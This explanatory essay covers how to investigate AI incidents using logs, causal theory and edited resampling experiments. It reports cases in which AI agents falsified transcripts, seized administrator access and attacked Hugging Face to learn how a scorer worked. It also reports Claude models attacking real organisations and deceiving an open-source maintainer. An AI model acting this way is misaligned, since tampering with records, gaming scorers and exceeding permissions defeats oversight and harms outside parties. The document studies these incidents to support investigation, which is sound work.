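The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These cases were all small tests and easy to recognise. More skilful falsification might leave no visible trace, but the investigators found no intermediate attempts, which they argue agents would probably have made first.

OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI hadn't observed these cases, or if the graders and monitors used a different record. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking the agents' conduct would have read transcripts like the ones they received.

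The message board record is similarly uncertain. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that stored it, so they could have edited or deleted old messages. The investigators think this is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and the earlier attempts the investigators saw had failed. But they had no transcripts from the later period, so they couldn't check.

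A record is weaker evidence if the system under investigation can write to it. Investigators can partly make up for this by comparing records kept in different places. If OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's platform logs show the same action at the same time, an agent would have had to change both in matching ways to deceive investigators. In this case, agents had access to parts of both companies' systems, so even a match isn't quite conclusive.

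In 2017, before these agents existed, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant details of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

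### The evidence about motive

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. This conclusion about their purpose is harder to support than the sequence of events.

Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI analyst read their transcripts and tagged every reason each agent gave for taking part. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or records of other agents' runs in 89, which is a small difference. The analyst also chose one main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. If it had wrongly chosen the scorer for 15 agents whose main reason was solutions or other runs, the two motives would be roughly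 equally common. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

The agents' circumstances are better evidence. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so there was no proper solution to steal. They had also worked out how to generate the answers the scorer expected, but didn't submit them because they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had got them. So they most obviously lacked information about the scorer.

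On the other hand, the tagged agents joined an attack that others had started. The search for Hugging Face credentials began two days earlier, when the agent that had founded the board came across a restricted dataset with records of another AI model's attempts at a similar test and thought they might be useful. That is closer to the second motive. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The three investigators hadn't seen that report when they published theirs, but OpenAI had drawn partly on their work, so the disagreement isn't simply due to the two teams being unaware of each other's evidence.

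Anthropic has since withdrawn a statement of this kind about its own incidents. In July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It still refers readers to the July report for a fuller account of the events.

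## What a causal explanation adds to a record

Anthropic's transcripts showed what Claude had done to other organisations' systems and what it had written while doing it. The company also made a claim, which it later withdrew, about why Claude had done it. That claim implied that Claude would have left the targets alone if it hadn't taken them for a simulation. A log of the actual run could not show this, because it could not record what would have happened in a different run.

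### Changing one thing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward each developed a theory of causation around imagined changes of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* compares their theories, and another entry, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), describes Woodward's. In Woodward's version, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. C and E are variables, so each must have at least two possible values. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C.

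In the insurer's case, C could be whether the outdated leaflet is in the context, and E could be the deadline in the reply. Saying that the leaflet caused the error then means that "30 days" would have been less likely without it, other things being equal. Replacing the leaflet just as a new snapshot came out wouldn't count as an intervention on the leaflet.

A good explanation of this kind also answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". If the leaflet had said 45 days, would the assistant have said 45? Would it have made the same mistake if the customer had quoted her policy? The answers may show that the leaflet matters only in some circumstances. A rule can be causal even if it holds only over a limited range. The encyclopedia's example is a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches so far that it breaks.

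### When two documents contain the same error

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is about one event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the second kind actual causation, and customer complaints are normally about actual causation. Lawyers use the "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The test works well unless a second factor would have produced the same result.

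Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases, revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The investigator first writes down the relevant variables and an equation for how each one depends on the others. The equations must settle the outcome completely, so for a language model the random numbers have to be part of the fixed background. A factor is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

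1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the factor had been different and some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) had stayed at the values they actually had.
3. The factor contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$Y(x', w) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, with the equations and the background fixed. The factor takes a different value $x'$, and a chosen set of other variables keeps its actual values $w$. If that set is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

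Now suppose that the insurer's search returned two documents with the old limit, the leaflet and a page of frequently asked questions. Either would have been enough to make the assistant write "30 days", and without both it would have written "60 days". This is overdetermination. Removing the leaflet changes nothing, because the FAQ page is still there, and removing the FAQ page changes nothing either. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the cause is the two documents together, and each is only part of it. The earlier versions counted each document as a cause in its own right, because they let the investigator imagine the other one away. (Halpern's own example is a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist.)

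The insurer would correct both documents under either version. But an engineer who relied on the but-for test, removing one document at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

In a case of pre-emption, one factor causes an outcome before a second factor can cause it. Suppose the insurer's scaffolding reads the retrieved documents in order and passes only the first deadline it finds to the model. It takes "30 days" from the leaflet and never reaches the FAQ page, which contains the same error. Without the leaflet, the scaffolding would have taken "30 days" from the FAQ page, so the leaflet again fails the but-for test.

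Under Halpern's definition, the leaflet is a cause and the FAQ page isn't, as most people would say. In the actual run, the program did not take its figure from the FAQ page. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the leaflet, the model receives no wrong deadline. Removing the FAQ page makes no difference, whichever actual facts the investigator holds fixed. In the usual version of this puzzle, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

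The result depends on including a variable for which document the program used, because the equations for the two cases are otherwise the same. An ordinary log of the scaffolding would record which document that was. But if both documents had gone into the model's context together, the investigator couldn't tell from any log of the text whether the model had relied on one or both, and would need evidence from inside the model.

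A reply may also depend on many small influences. Halpern discusses an election won by 17 votes to 2. No single vote decided the result, but if eight of the winner's supporters had switched, the winner would have lost 9 to 10. Similarly, if a chatbot's flattering tone came from seventeen encouraging remarks spread over a long conversation, an investigator could remove any one of them without changing the tone.

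Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. It also compares twelve definitions of its own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right and aims only to show that his is useful. An incident report is therefore clearer if it states what would have happened without each of the two documents, and without both, than if it only calls one of them "the cause".

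### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose the insurer's search returned only the leaflet, and the insurer has established that the assistant would have written "60 days" without it. The insurer then knows that the leaflet changed the answer, but the provider's engineers may also want to know what process inside the model led from the leaflet to "30". The model might have copied the figure. Or the leaflet's wording might have prompted a stock phrase from training, in which case the model would have written "30 days" even if the leaflet had said 45. The insurer's finding is consistent with both explanations.

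In medicine too, a randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how it works, as the encyclopedia's 2023 entry points out. Some philosophers think an explanation gets better as it includes more of the relevant mechanism, while others think leaving out detail can improve it or at least do no harm. The insurer doesn't need to know the mechanism, because it can fix its problem by replacing the leaflet. The provider might need to, because a model that copies figures and one that falls back on stock phrases will go wrong with different documents.

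A third question is what in training gave the model this tendency. Even if the engineers found the exact components that copied the figure, they wouldn't know whether the tendency came from the original training on web text or from later fine-tuning on support conversations where the right answer was always in the supplied document.

Knowing about the training doesn't answer the other questions either. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers can write the code that trains a network in a few screens of text and understand it well enough to teach it. They still can't say how the trained network decides that a picture shows a cat. Similarly, OpenAI knew it had added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training signals, but it couldn't tell from this whether a particular flattering reply owed more to a tendency to flatter that the model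 learned in training or to the user having sought compliments earlier in the conversation.

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, distinguished an event's causal history from the inner workings that make up the event. The causal history of "30 days" includes the model's training, months before the reply, and its context, moments before. The model's internal process belongs to the inner workings. Testing the role of each requires a different intervention. An investigator can change the context by editing a document, and the process by altering the model's internal numbers during a run. Testing a claim about training may mean training another model on different data, which an insurer could hardly do.

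### Why this output rather than another

The question "Why did the assistant write '30 days'?" is still ambiguous. Philosophers illustrate the problem with the American bank robber Willie Sutton. Someone who asks why he robbed banks may want to know why he chose banks rather than sweet shops, or why he robbed them rather than painting them pink. In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Elliott Sober discusses this example and several accounts of what it takes to explain one thing rather than another.

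The insurer's customer probably wants to know why she got "30" rather than "60", and the leaflet explains that well. Her lawyer might ask why the assistant gave a figure at all rather than passing her to a human. The leaflet is a poor explanation for that, and a system prompt instruction to answer briefly and directly might explain it better.

Peter Lipton's approach suits another contrast, between two customers who asked the same thing and got different replies. To explain why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, a brain disease that only people with advanced syphilis develop, a doctor can point out that only Jones had syphilis. This explanation is good even though most people with advanced syphilis never develop paresis. Similarly, the leaflet could explain why this customer rather than the other got the wrong deadline, even if most people whose search returned the leaflet got the right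 one.

Sober objects that this approach doesn't fit every contrast. A strong bias towards heads would explain why a coin landed heads rather than tails, even though there is only one toss and no second history to compare it with. The contrast "30 rather than 60" is also about a single run.

Sober therefore proposes a condition that covers both. A factor X explains why E happened rather than A only if X describes what brought E about and kept A from happening, and X makes E more probable than A. Suppose the leaflet had raised the probability of "30" from 0.02 to 0.3 while "60" remained at 0.6. The leaflet would have made the error fifteen times as likely, but under this condition it wouldn't explain why the assistant wrote "30" rather than "60", because "60" would still have been more probable.

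### Would a complete log be an explanation?

A computer scientist might think that this is more philosophy than a computer program needs. People and diseases have hidden causes, but engineers can inspect every step of a program. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The output follows from the weights, the context, the settings, the random numbers and the details of the arithmetic.
2. A company could record all of these, along with every number the model computed on the way.
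3. Anyone with the record could derive the output from it, step by step and without gaps.
4. To derive an event from earlier conditions and the rules that govern them is to explain it.
5. A complete record therefore explains the output.

The first three premises are sound enough. Recording everything would be expensive, but exact replay shows that the derivation can work in practice. The fourth premise is a philosophical theory that Carl Hempel defended from the 1940s onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular conditions, which shows that it was to be expected. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity.

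The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun is at angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is at 45°, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Somebody who measured the shadow could equally well deduce that the pole is ten metres high, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Cutting a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow, whereas lighting up part of the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the pole.

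The same thing can happen with a model's numbers. The toy support assistant computed its token scores from a hidden vector of two numbers. An engineer with two of the scores and the learned vectors of those two tokens could normally solve two equations and recover the hidden vector. The deduction would be valid, even though the scores did not help produce the vector.

A defender of complete logging can fairly reply that the log also shows the order of the computer's calculations, so the defender can reject any deduction that does not follow that order.

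Irrelevant detail is a harder problem. In an example of Salmon's, John Jones takes birth control pills, no man who takes them gets pregnant, and so Jones doesn't get pregnant. The deduction is sound and starts from earlier conditions, but the pills aren't why he doesn't get pregnant. A complete log of the insurer's run may contain thousands of details that are irrelevant in the same way. The derivation uses the greeting in the system prompt, the customer's name and all the weights. Most of these could probably have been somewhat different without changing "30", but the log of one run doesn't show which ones. If premise 4 required an explanation to pick out what made a difference, premise 3 would no longer be enough to support the conclusion.

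Lillicrap and Kording instead object that people can't understand a list of operations that long. They think that, so far at least, understanding has required a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Networks that recognise everyday objects can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 numbers, and even the compressed versions mean nothing to a human reader. In 2015, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* had already asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network whose every connection and training example is known, and whether scientists could reach that understanding without measuring every detail.

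This shows that a full listing of a network isn't an understanding of it, but one output may be much simpler to explain than the network that produced it. If the leaflet was the only thing in the context that mattered, and the model copied its figure, one sentence can state both facts, however complicated the other weights are. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day understand trained networks. Research has advanced much since 2019, though *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes a field with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework for interpreting them.

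The defender can make the weaker claim that an explanation exists in principle, even if nobody has found it, because the provider can access every activation (a number that the model computes during a run) and run the model again with any of them changed. The philosopher Peter Railton had a similar idea, the "ideal explanatory text", which would contain every cause and law behind an event. In his view, everyday explanations work by conveying a little of that text.

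This is plausible as a claim about what exists, since the model works by ordinary physical processes, but it has odd results as an account of explanation. In Railton's own example, saying that the ideal text has more than a hundred words would count as part of an explanation, because it narrows down what the text could be. The encyclopedia's entry on scientific explanation adds that information can't help people understand something if nobody has it.

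The weaker claim also no longer supports the original conclusion. If the provider has to rerun the model with changes to find the explanation, the record didn't contain it. The record and the weights do make the search possible, which is an advantage over studying a brain.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin with much the same point. They imagine scientists who could record and alter anything in a brain, ask how much work would remain, and note that researchers are often in that position with artificial networks. Much of the remaining work is to find a simpler description at the right level. They give the example of a network with thirteen variables that, in effect, checks whether its first two inputs match, whether its last two match, and whether those two answers agree.

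That sentence is far easier to use than the grids of weights, but Geiger and colleagues require such a simple description to predict the effects of interventions as well as match past outputs. If an engineer sets the part of the network that stands for "the last two match" to "yes", the network's output must change, or stay the same, exactly as the description implies.

### Explaining a random draw

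So far we have treated the random numbers as fixed. Now suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the insurer's model gave probabilities of 0.6 to "60", 0.3 to "30" and 0.1 to "90", and sampling picked "30".

Investigators can look for an explanation of the 0.3 probability by asking what would have changed it. Removing the leaflet might have lowered it to 0.02. Halving the temperature would have lowered it to about 0.20, because that squares each probability before the software rescales them to add up to one (0.09 / 0.46). The leaflet, the weights and the temperature can't explain why the draw landed on "30" rather than "60", because they would have been the same either way.

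In a similar case, somebody draws a green ball at random from an urn where 20% of the balls are green and the rest are red. Salmon and Sober agree that the urn's contents don't explain why the ball was green rather than red, but Sober adds that they do explain why it was green rather than purple. By the same reasoning, the model's probabilities can explain why the assistant wrote "30" rather than "90", but not why it wrote "30" rather than "60".

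Philosophers disagree about whether a low probability can explain an outcome. Hempel thought that a statistical explanation had to make the outcome probable, which would rule out a probability of 0.3. Salmon and Richard Jeffrey thought that a small probability could explain as well as a large one. If both parents carry one copy each of versions A and B of a gene, a quarter of their children on average will inherit two copies of A, and the process of inheritance seems to explain those children as well as it explains the rest. Awkwardly, the same facts would then explain the assistant's answer whether it wrote "30" or "60".

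In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000, online 2022), Michael Strevens argues that physicists have in practice treated an explanation as better when it gives the event a higher probability. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (online 2022) replies with cases from biology in which scientists accepted theories because their probabilities were correct, whether high or low.

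Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects the assumption, which all of them share, that single events can be explained statistically. He thinks quantum mechanics explains why a radium atom has a certain probability of decaying in a given time, but not why a particular atom decayed, however high the probability was. An explanation has to show what the outcome depended on, and the probability is the same whether or not the atom decays. He also argues that scientists lose nothing by giving up statistical explanations of single events, since they judge a theory by whether its probabilities are accurate.

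Checking a probability doesn't require settling this dispute. Woodward notes that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has only a 0.0275 chance of landing heads exactly 700 times in 1,000, yet 700 heads would be good evidence for the 0.7. Likewise, a token with a probability of 0.3 has a 0.0275 chance of appearing in exactly 300 of 1,000 runs. If the provider ran the insurer's request 1,000 times and got "30" exactly 300 times, that would still strongly support the figure of 0.3.

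One case makes Woodward's position look too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes a cat that dies because a radioactive source happened to decay. The decay was a matter of chance, but the cat would have lived without the source, so bringing in the source seems to help explain the death.

The leaflet could be like the source if "30" had been impossible without it. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, but some services discard unlikely tokens before sampling, so the leaflet could have raised the probability of "30" from zero to 0.3. Most people would then say the customer got the wrong deadline because of the leaflet. On Woodward's newer view, the leaflet would explain only the rise in probability. If "30" had a probability of 0.1 without the leaflet, the case is less clear on any view, because the assistant might have written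 it anyway.

A token draw also differs from radioactive decay because its random numbers come from an algorithm. A provider that saved the seed can work out exactly why the draw produced the token it did. A different seed might well have produced "60", so the seed passes the but-for test.

It is still a very weak explanation, because the connection holds over a much narrower range than the spring's. With one extra comma in the question, the same seed might give a different deadline. If the provider replaced the seed with another random one, the assistant would still have a 0.3 probability of writing "30". The insurer can make its assistant more reliable by lowering that probability, but not by looking for better seeds.

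## Testing causes by re-running the model with changes

To find out why "30 days" was so likely, the insurer can give the same model the recorded context with one change and count how often the wrong deadline still appears. Drawing many new continuations from a recorded point is called resampling, and doing so after changing the context is called edited resampling. For example, the insurer can run the model without the old leaflet to test whether the error becomes less likely.

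The method doesn't need an exact replay. Rounding differences between servers may change a few runs, but they rarely matter to a rate measured over hundreds of runs. A customer with ordinary access to the right snapshot can therefore use the method if somebody saved the context.

### The procedure

1. Choose a point in the transcript and discard everything after it. The insurer cuts just after the search has returned its documents, before the assistant's reply.
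2. Continue from that point many times without changing anything. These runs show how often the model produces the output anyway.
3. Change one thing in the context and draw the same number of continuations, with the same snapshot and settings. Alternate between the two versions, so that a faulty server doesn't affect only one of them.
4. Grade every continuation by the same rule. The insurer only has to check which deadline the reply gives. For an agent's actions, the grader is often another AI model.
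5. Compare the rates.

Suppose the insurer tries four versions of the leaflet, with 200 runs of each. The numbers, like the insurer, are invented:

| Leaflet in the context | "30 days" | "60 days" | "45 days" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, unedited | 184 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Old, with a different phone number | 183 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Old, with "30" changed to "45" | 3 | 16 | 180 | 1 |
| New | 6 | 192 | 0 | 2 |

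The wrong deadline appears in 92% of runs with the old leaflet and 3% with the new one, a difference of 89 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.044,$$

or about 4 points either way.

The phone number edit is a control. It tests whether the model answers differently just because the text was edited, and here it didn't. The 45-day version tests whether the assistant was copying the figure or using a stock phrase. The assistant wrote "45" in 180 runs, so it was almost certainly copying.

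The edit determines what is being compared. Deleting the leaflet would compare it with having no leaflet, and the assistant might then guess. If two retrieved documents contain the same mistake, investigators should also try changing both together. Trying many edits makes false positives more likely. Out of 40 edits with no real effect, about two will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so investigators should check a surprising result with a fresh set of runs.

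### From a rate to one reply

The customer complained about a single reply, and the 89 points describe hundreds of them. Pearl's measure for the single case is the probability of necessity. Among runs that had the old leaflet and gave the wrong deadline, it is the share that would not have done so with the new leaflet:

$$PN = P(Y_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid X = \text{old},\ Y = 1)$$

$X$ is the leaflet in the context, and $Y$ is 1 if the deadline is wrong. $Y_{\text{new}}$ is the value $Y$ would have had in the same run with the new leaflet.

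The two error rates alone don't determine this share, because they don't show which runs would have gone wrong both ways. But Pearl and his fellow computer scientist Jin Tian showed in 2000 that the rates set limits on it. If $p_1$ is the error rate with the old leaflet and $p_0$ the rate with the new one, then

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

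These bounds assume that leaflets were assigned to runs independently of everything else that affects the answer. The experiment meets this condition because the insurer assigns the leaflets itself. The runs also have to resemble the original one. If the customer's request went to a faulty server, the 92% may not apply to her.

For the insurer, the bounds are 0.97 and 1. Of 200 runs, 184 go wrong with the old leaflet, and at most six of those would also have gone wrong with the new one. At least 178 of the 184 errors therefore depended on the old leaflet, which gives the lower bound of 0.97. Allowing for sampling error would reduce it to about 0.93, which is still good evidence that the leaflet caused this customer's wrong deadline.

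Suppose the rates had been 50% and 40%. With 200 runs of each version, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. More runs would make the difference more precise, but the bounds on the probability of necessity would still be 0.2 and 1. The 80 runs that go wrong with the new leaflet could all be among the 100 that go wrong with the old one, so that only 20 of the 100 went wrong because of the old leaflet, or they could be 80 different runs, so that all 100 did.

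The second possibility sounds far-fetched, since it means that the correct leaflet would cause mistakes the outdated one would have avoided. With random sampling, it can happen. Suppose that the model is choosing between "30" and "60", with probabilities of 0.5 each with the old leaflet and 0.4 and 0.6 with the new one. The probability of necessity then depends on the order in which the software lays the two tokens along the line from 0 to 1:

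- If it always puts "30" first, any draw below 0.5 gives "30" with the old leaflet, and any draw below 0.4 also gives "30" with the new one. Only draws between 0.4 and 0.5 depend on the leaflet, so the probability of necessity is 0.2.
- If it puts the more probable token first, and "30" first when they are level, "30" takes up 0 to 0.5 with the old leaflet and 0.6 to 1 with the new one. No draw gives "30" both times, so the probability of necessity is 1.

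Both programs have the same error rates, so the verdict on one customer's reply would depend on how a programmer sorted a list. The insurer could truthfully report that the old leaflet made errors somewhat more common, but it couldn't attribute the error in that reply to the leaflet.

Civil courts often ask whether something was more likely than not a cause. The lower bound on that probability exceeds one half only when the edit cuts the error rate by more than half.

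### Anthropic's replays

A configuration error connected Claude models' security exercises to the internet, and in four incidents the models got into real organisations' systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published edited-resampling experiments on three of those incidents.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 adopted a plan that could harm outsiders and pursued it for hours. Anthropic's first explanation was that the model mistook the internet for a simulation. If so, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the model.

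Anthropic cut the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, and added details suggesting that the system it was dealing with was real. The share of runs in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, so it can't simply have overlooked the details. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without them. The details also made no clear difference to its actions when the transcript was cut at an earlier point.

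A more explicit edit did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So part of the first explanation still holds, because Mythos 5 would not have taken that route if it had been certain the system was real. Doubt about whether the system was a replica would not have stopped it, and the original transcript already gave it plenty of reason for doubt.

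Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. This rate fell to 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two and three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that the model carried on mainly because it had already started.

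The experiment supports that reading, but the 40% doesn't measure how well a reminder would work in a live run. The later turns apparently came from the original transcript, in which nobody had given a reminder, so the edited context showed a model receiving an instruction and ignoring it three times. In a live run, Mythos 5 would have stopped before producing those turns nine times out of ten. An investigator could separate the effect of the reminder's age from the effect of the disobedient example by replacing those turns with unrelated, harmless ones.

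Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different edits. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it went on to engage with the company's systems:

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | More intrusive actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
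| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had no visible effect, but evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission had a large one. These percentages are what 48 runs of each version would give. With that many runs, the margin of error on the 2-point difference between the first two rows would be about 19 points, so the business record could still have had a moderate effect. The 46-point drop after the notice is well outside that margin.

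### A stop that looked like luck

In July, Anthropic compared an older model with its latest one. The older model continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet. The latest, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that it was on the open internet. Near the end of its run, it noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and left it alone.

Anthropic resampled from that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The July report contains a contrast between the original run and these resampled runs only because the original was unusual.

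The model might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.49). But if whatever made it continue once also made it continue the next time, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Even so, the company's name seems to have caused the stop. When Anthropic replaced it with an invented name, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never stopped. Putting 5.5% and 0% into the formula gives a probability of necessity of 1, but this overstates the evidence because a rare event may not appear in a limited number of runs. If each version had 200 runs, the true stop rate with the invented name could be as high as 1.5%, and the lower bound would fall to about 0.73. The real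 name was probably necessary for the stop but far from sufficient, since the model stopped in only 5.5% of the runs that used it.

Anthropic also prefilled the model's next piece of reasoning, meaning that it wrote the beginning itself. The model stopped in every run when the prefilled sentence asserted that the situation was real, and in none when it asserted that the situation was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. Some of that rise may be chance, but it shows why a control edit is useful. The 100% stopping rate is most fairly compared with the 14%, because in both sets of runs the reasoning began with words the model hadn't written.

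Anthropic also changed the instructions to tell the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model's original target went offline, the model gave up within four turns in every run. From a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The lack of an acceptable way to quit was probably one cause of the incident, but the effect of providing one depended on when Anthropic did so.

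### A second incident and two sets of experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this wasn't a repeat of the configuration error.

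AISI did find a different error. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the information it needed, so the faulty instructions weren't necessary for the behaviour, though they may have made it more common.

AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the incident on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0–13% of runs under similar conditions. Swapping the model changes the weights while the context stays the same, so a gap this wide is strong evidence that the weights mattered.

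The 83% comes from replays that Anthropic began from a transcript that had already led to an attack. By the point where the replays began, the model had tried the intended methods and failed, and had noticed an outside target. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in exercises of this kind. The model took any unauthorised action in only 21% of its original runs.

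The low figures for the other models also need careful interpretation, because those models were continuing a transcript they hadn't written. In its September replays, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the next harmful step when continuing Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never declined when continuing the research model's, so a ranking of models from one transcript may not hold for another. AISI also tested other models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a range of similar scenarios and, according to The Indian Express, found the same kind of unauthorised behaviour.

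### Why the two bodies' edits had different effects

Both organisations tried telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person, and the results seem to conflict. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic edited the model's own notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. When Anthropic did this before the attack, the model began the attack in 13% of runs, down from 83%. (Kumari's article also gives 13% as the top of the range for other models, which may be a coincidence.) Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped voluntarily in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

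AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, like those that software uses to shorten a long context. It then let the model continue, or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The Indian Express reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 would describe the attack as harmful when asked and then carry it out.

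One possible reason is that AISI's runs started from a higher rate. According to Infobae, AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked in almost all of them, and an edit has less visible effect on a rate close to 100%. But a rough calculation suggests that the higher starting rate isn't a sufficient explanation. A fall from 83% to 13% divides the odds of attacking by about 33, from 4.9:1 to 0.15:1. If AISI's unedited rate was 98%, or 49:1, an equally strong edit would have lowered it to about 60%, which AISI would have noticed.

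The stage of the attack is a better explanation. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's evidence was weaker once the attack had begun, because raising the stopping rate from 2% to 5% reduces the odds of continuing by a factor of only 2.6. If AISI's summary described a plan that Mythos 5 had already adopted and partly carried out, AISI's result would match Anthropic's later replays rather than the earlier ones. But AISI asked the model about "proceeding" to attack, which suggests that at least part of the attack was still to come.

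The summary itself may also have mattered. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributes the momentum to the model's notes on its progress, which led it to treat its approach as already validated. A summary of the model's actions is similar to those notes, and it leaves out most of the false starts and doubts in a full transcript. In the September investigation, Anthropic found that summaries could shift the model's stated views in either direction. The share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact fell to almost zero after the software first condensed its context, then rose to about 40% after the second time.

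An experiment that varied both timing and format could settle most of this. It would put an identically worded warning into the full transcript and into a summary, once before the attack and once during it. If only timing mattered, the warning would work before the attack in both formats. If the summary was responsible, the warning would work in the full transcript but fail in the summary, even before the attack.

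### Behaviour carried over from earlier steps

When an investigator changes an input and re-runs the model from a later point in the transcript, the earlier replies stay the same, even if the change would have altered them. Suppose the insurer's customer had asked about her deadline twice, and the assistant had answered "30 days" both times. If the insurer replaces the leaflet and re-runs the model from just before the second answer, the first answer is still in the context. The assistant may repeat it to stay consistent, which would make the leaflet look less important than it was.

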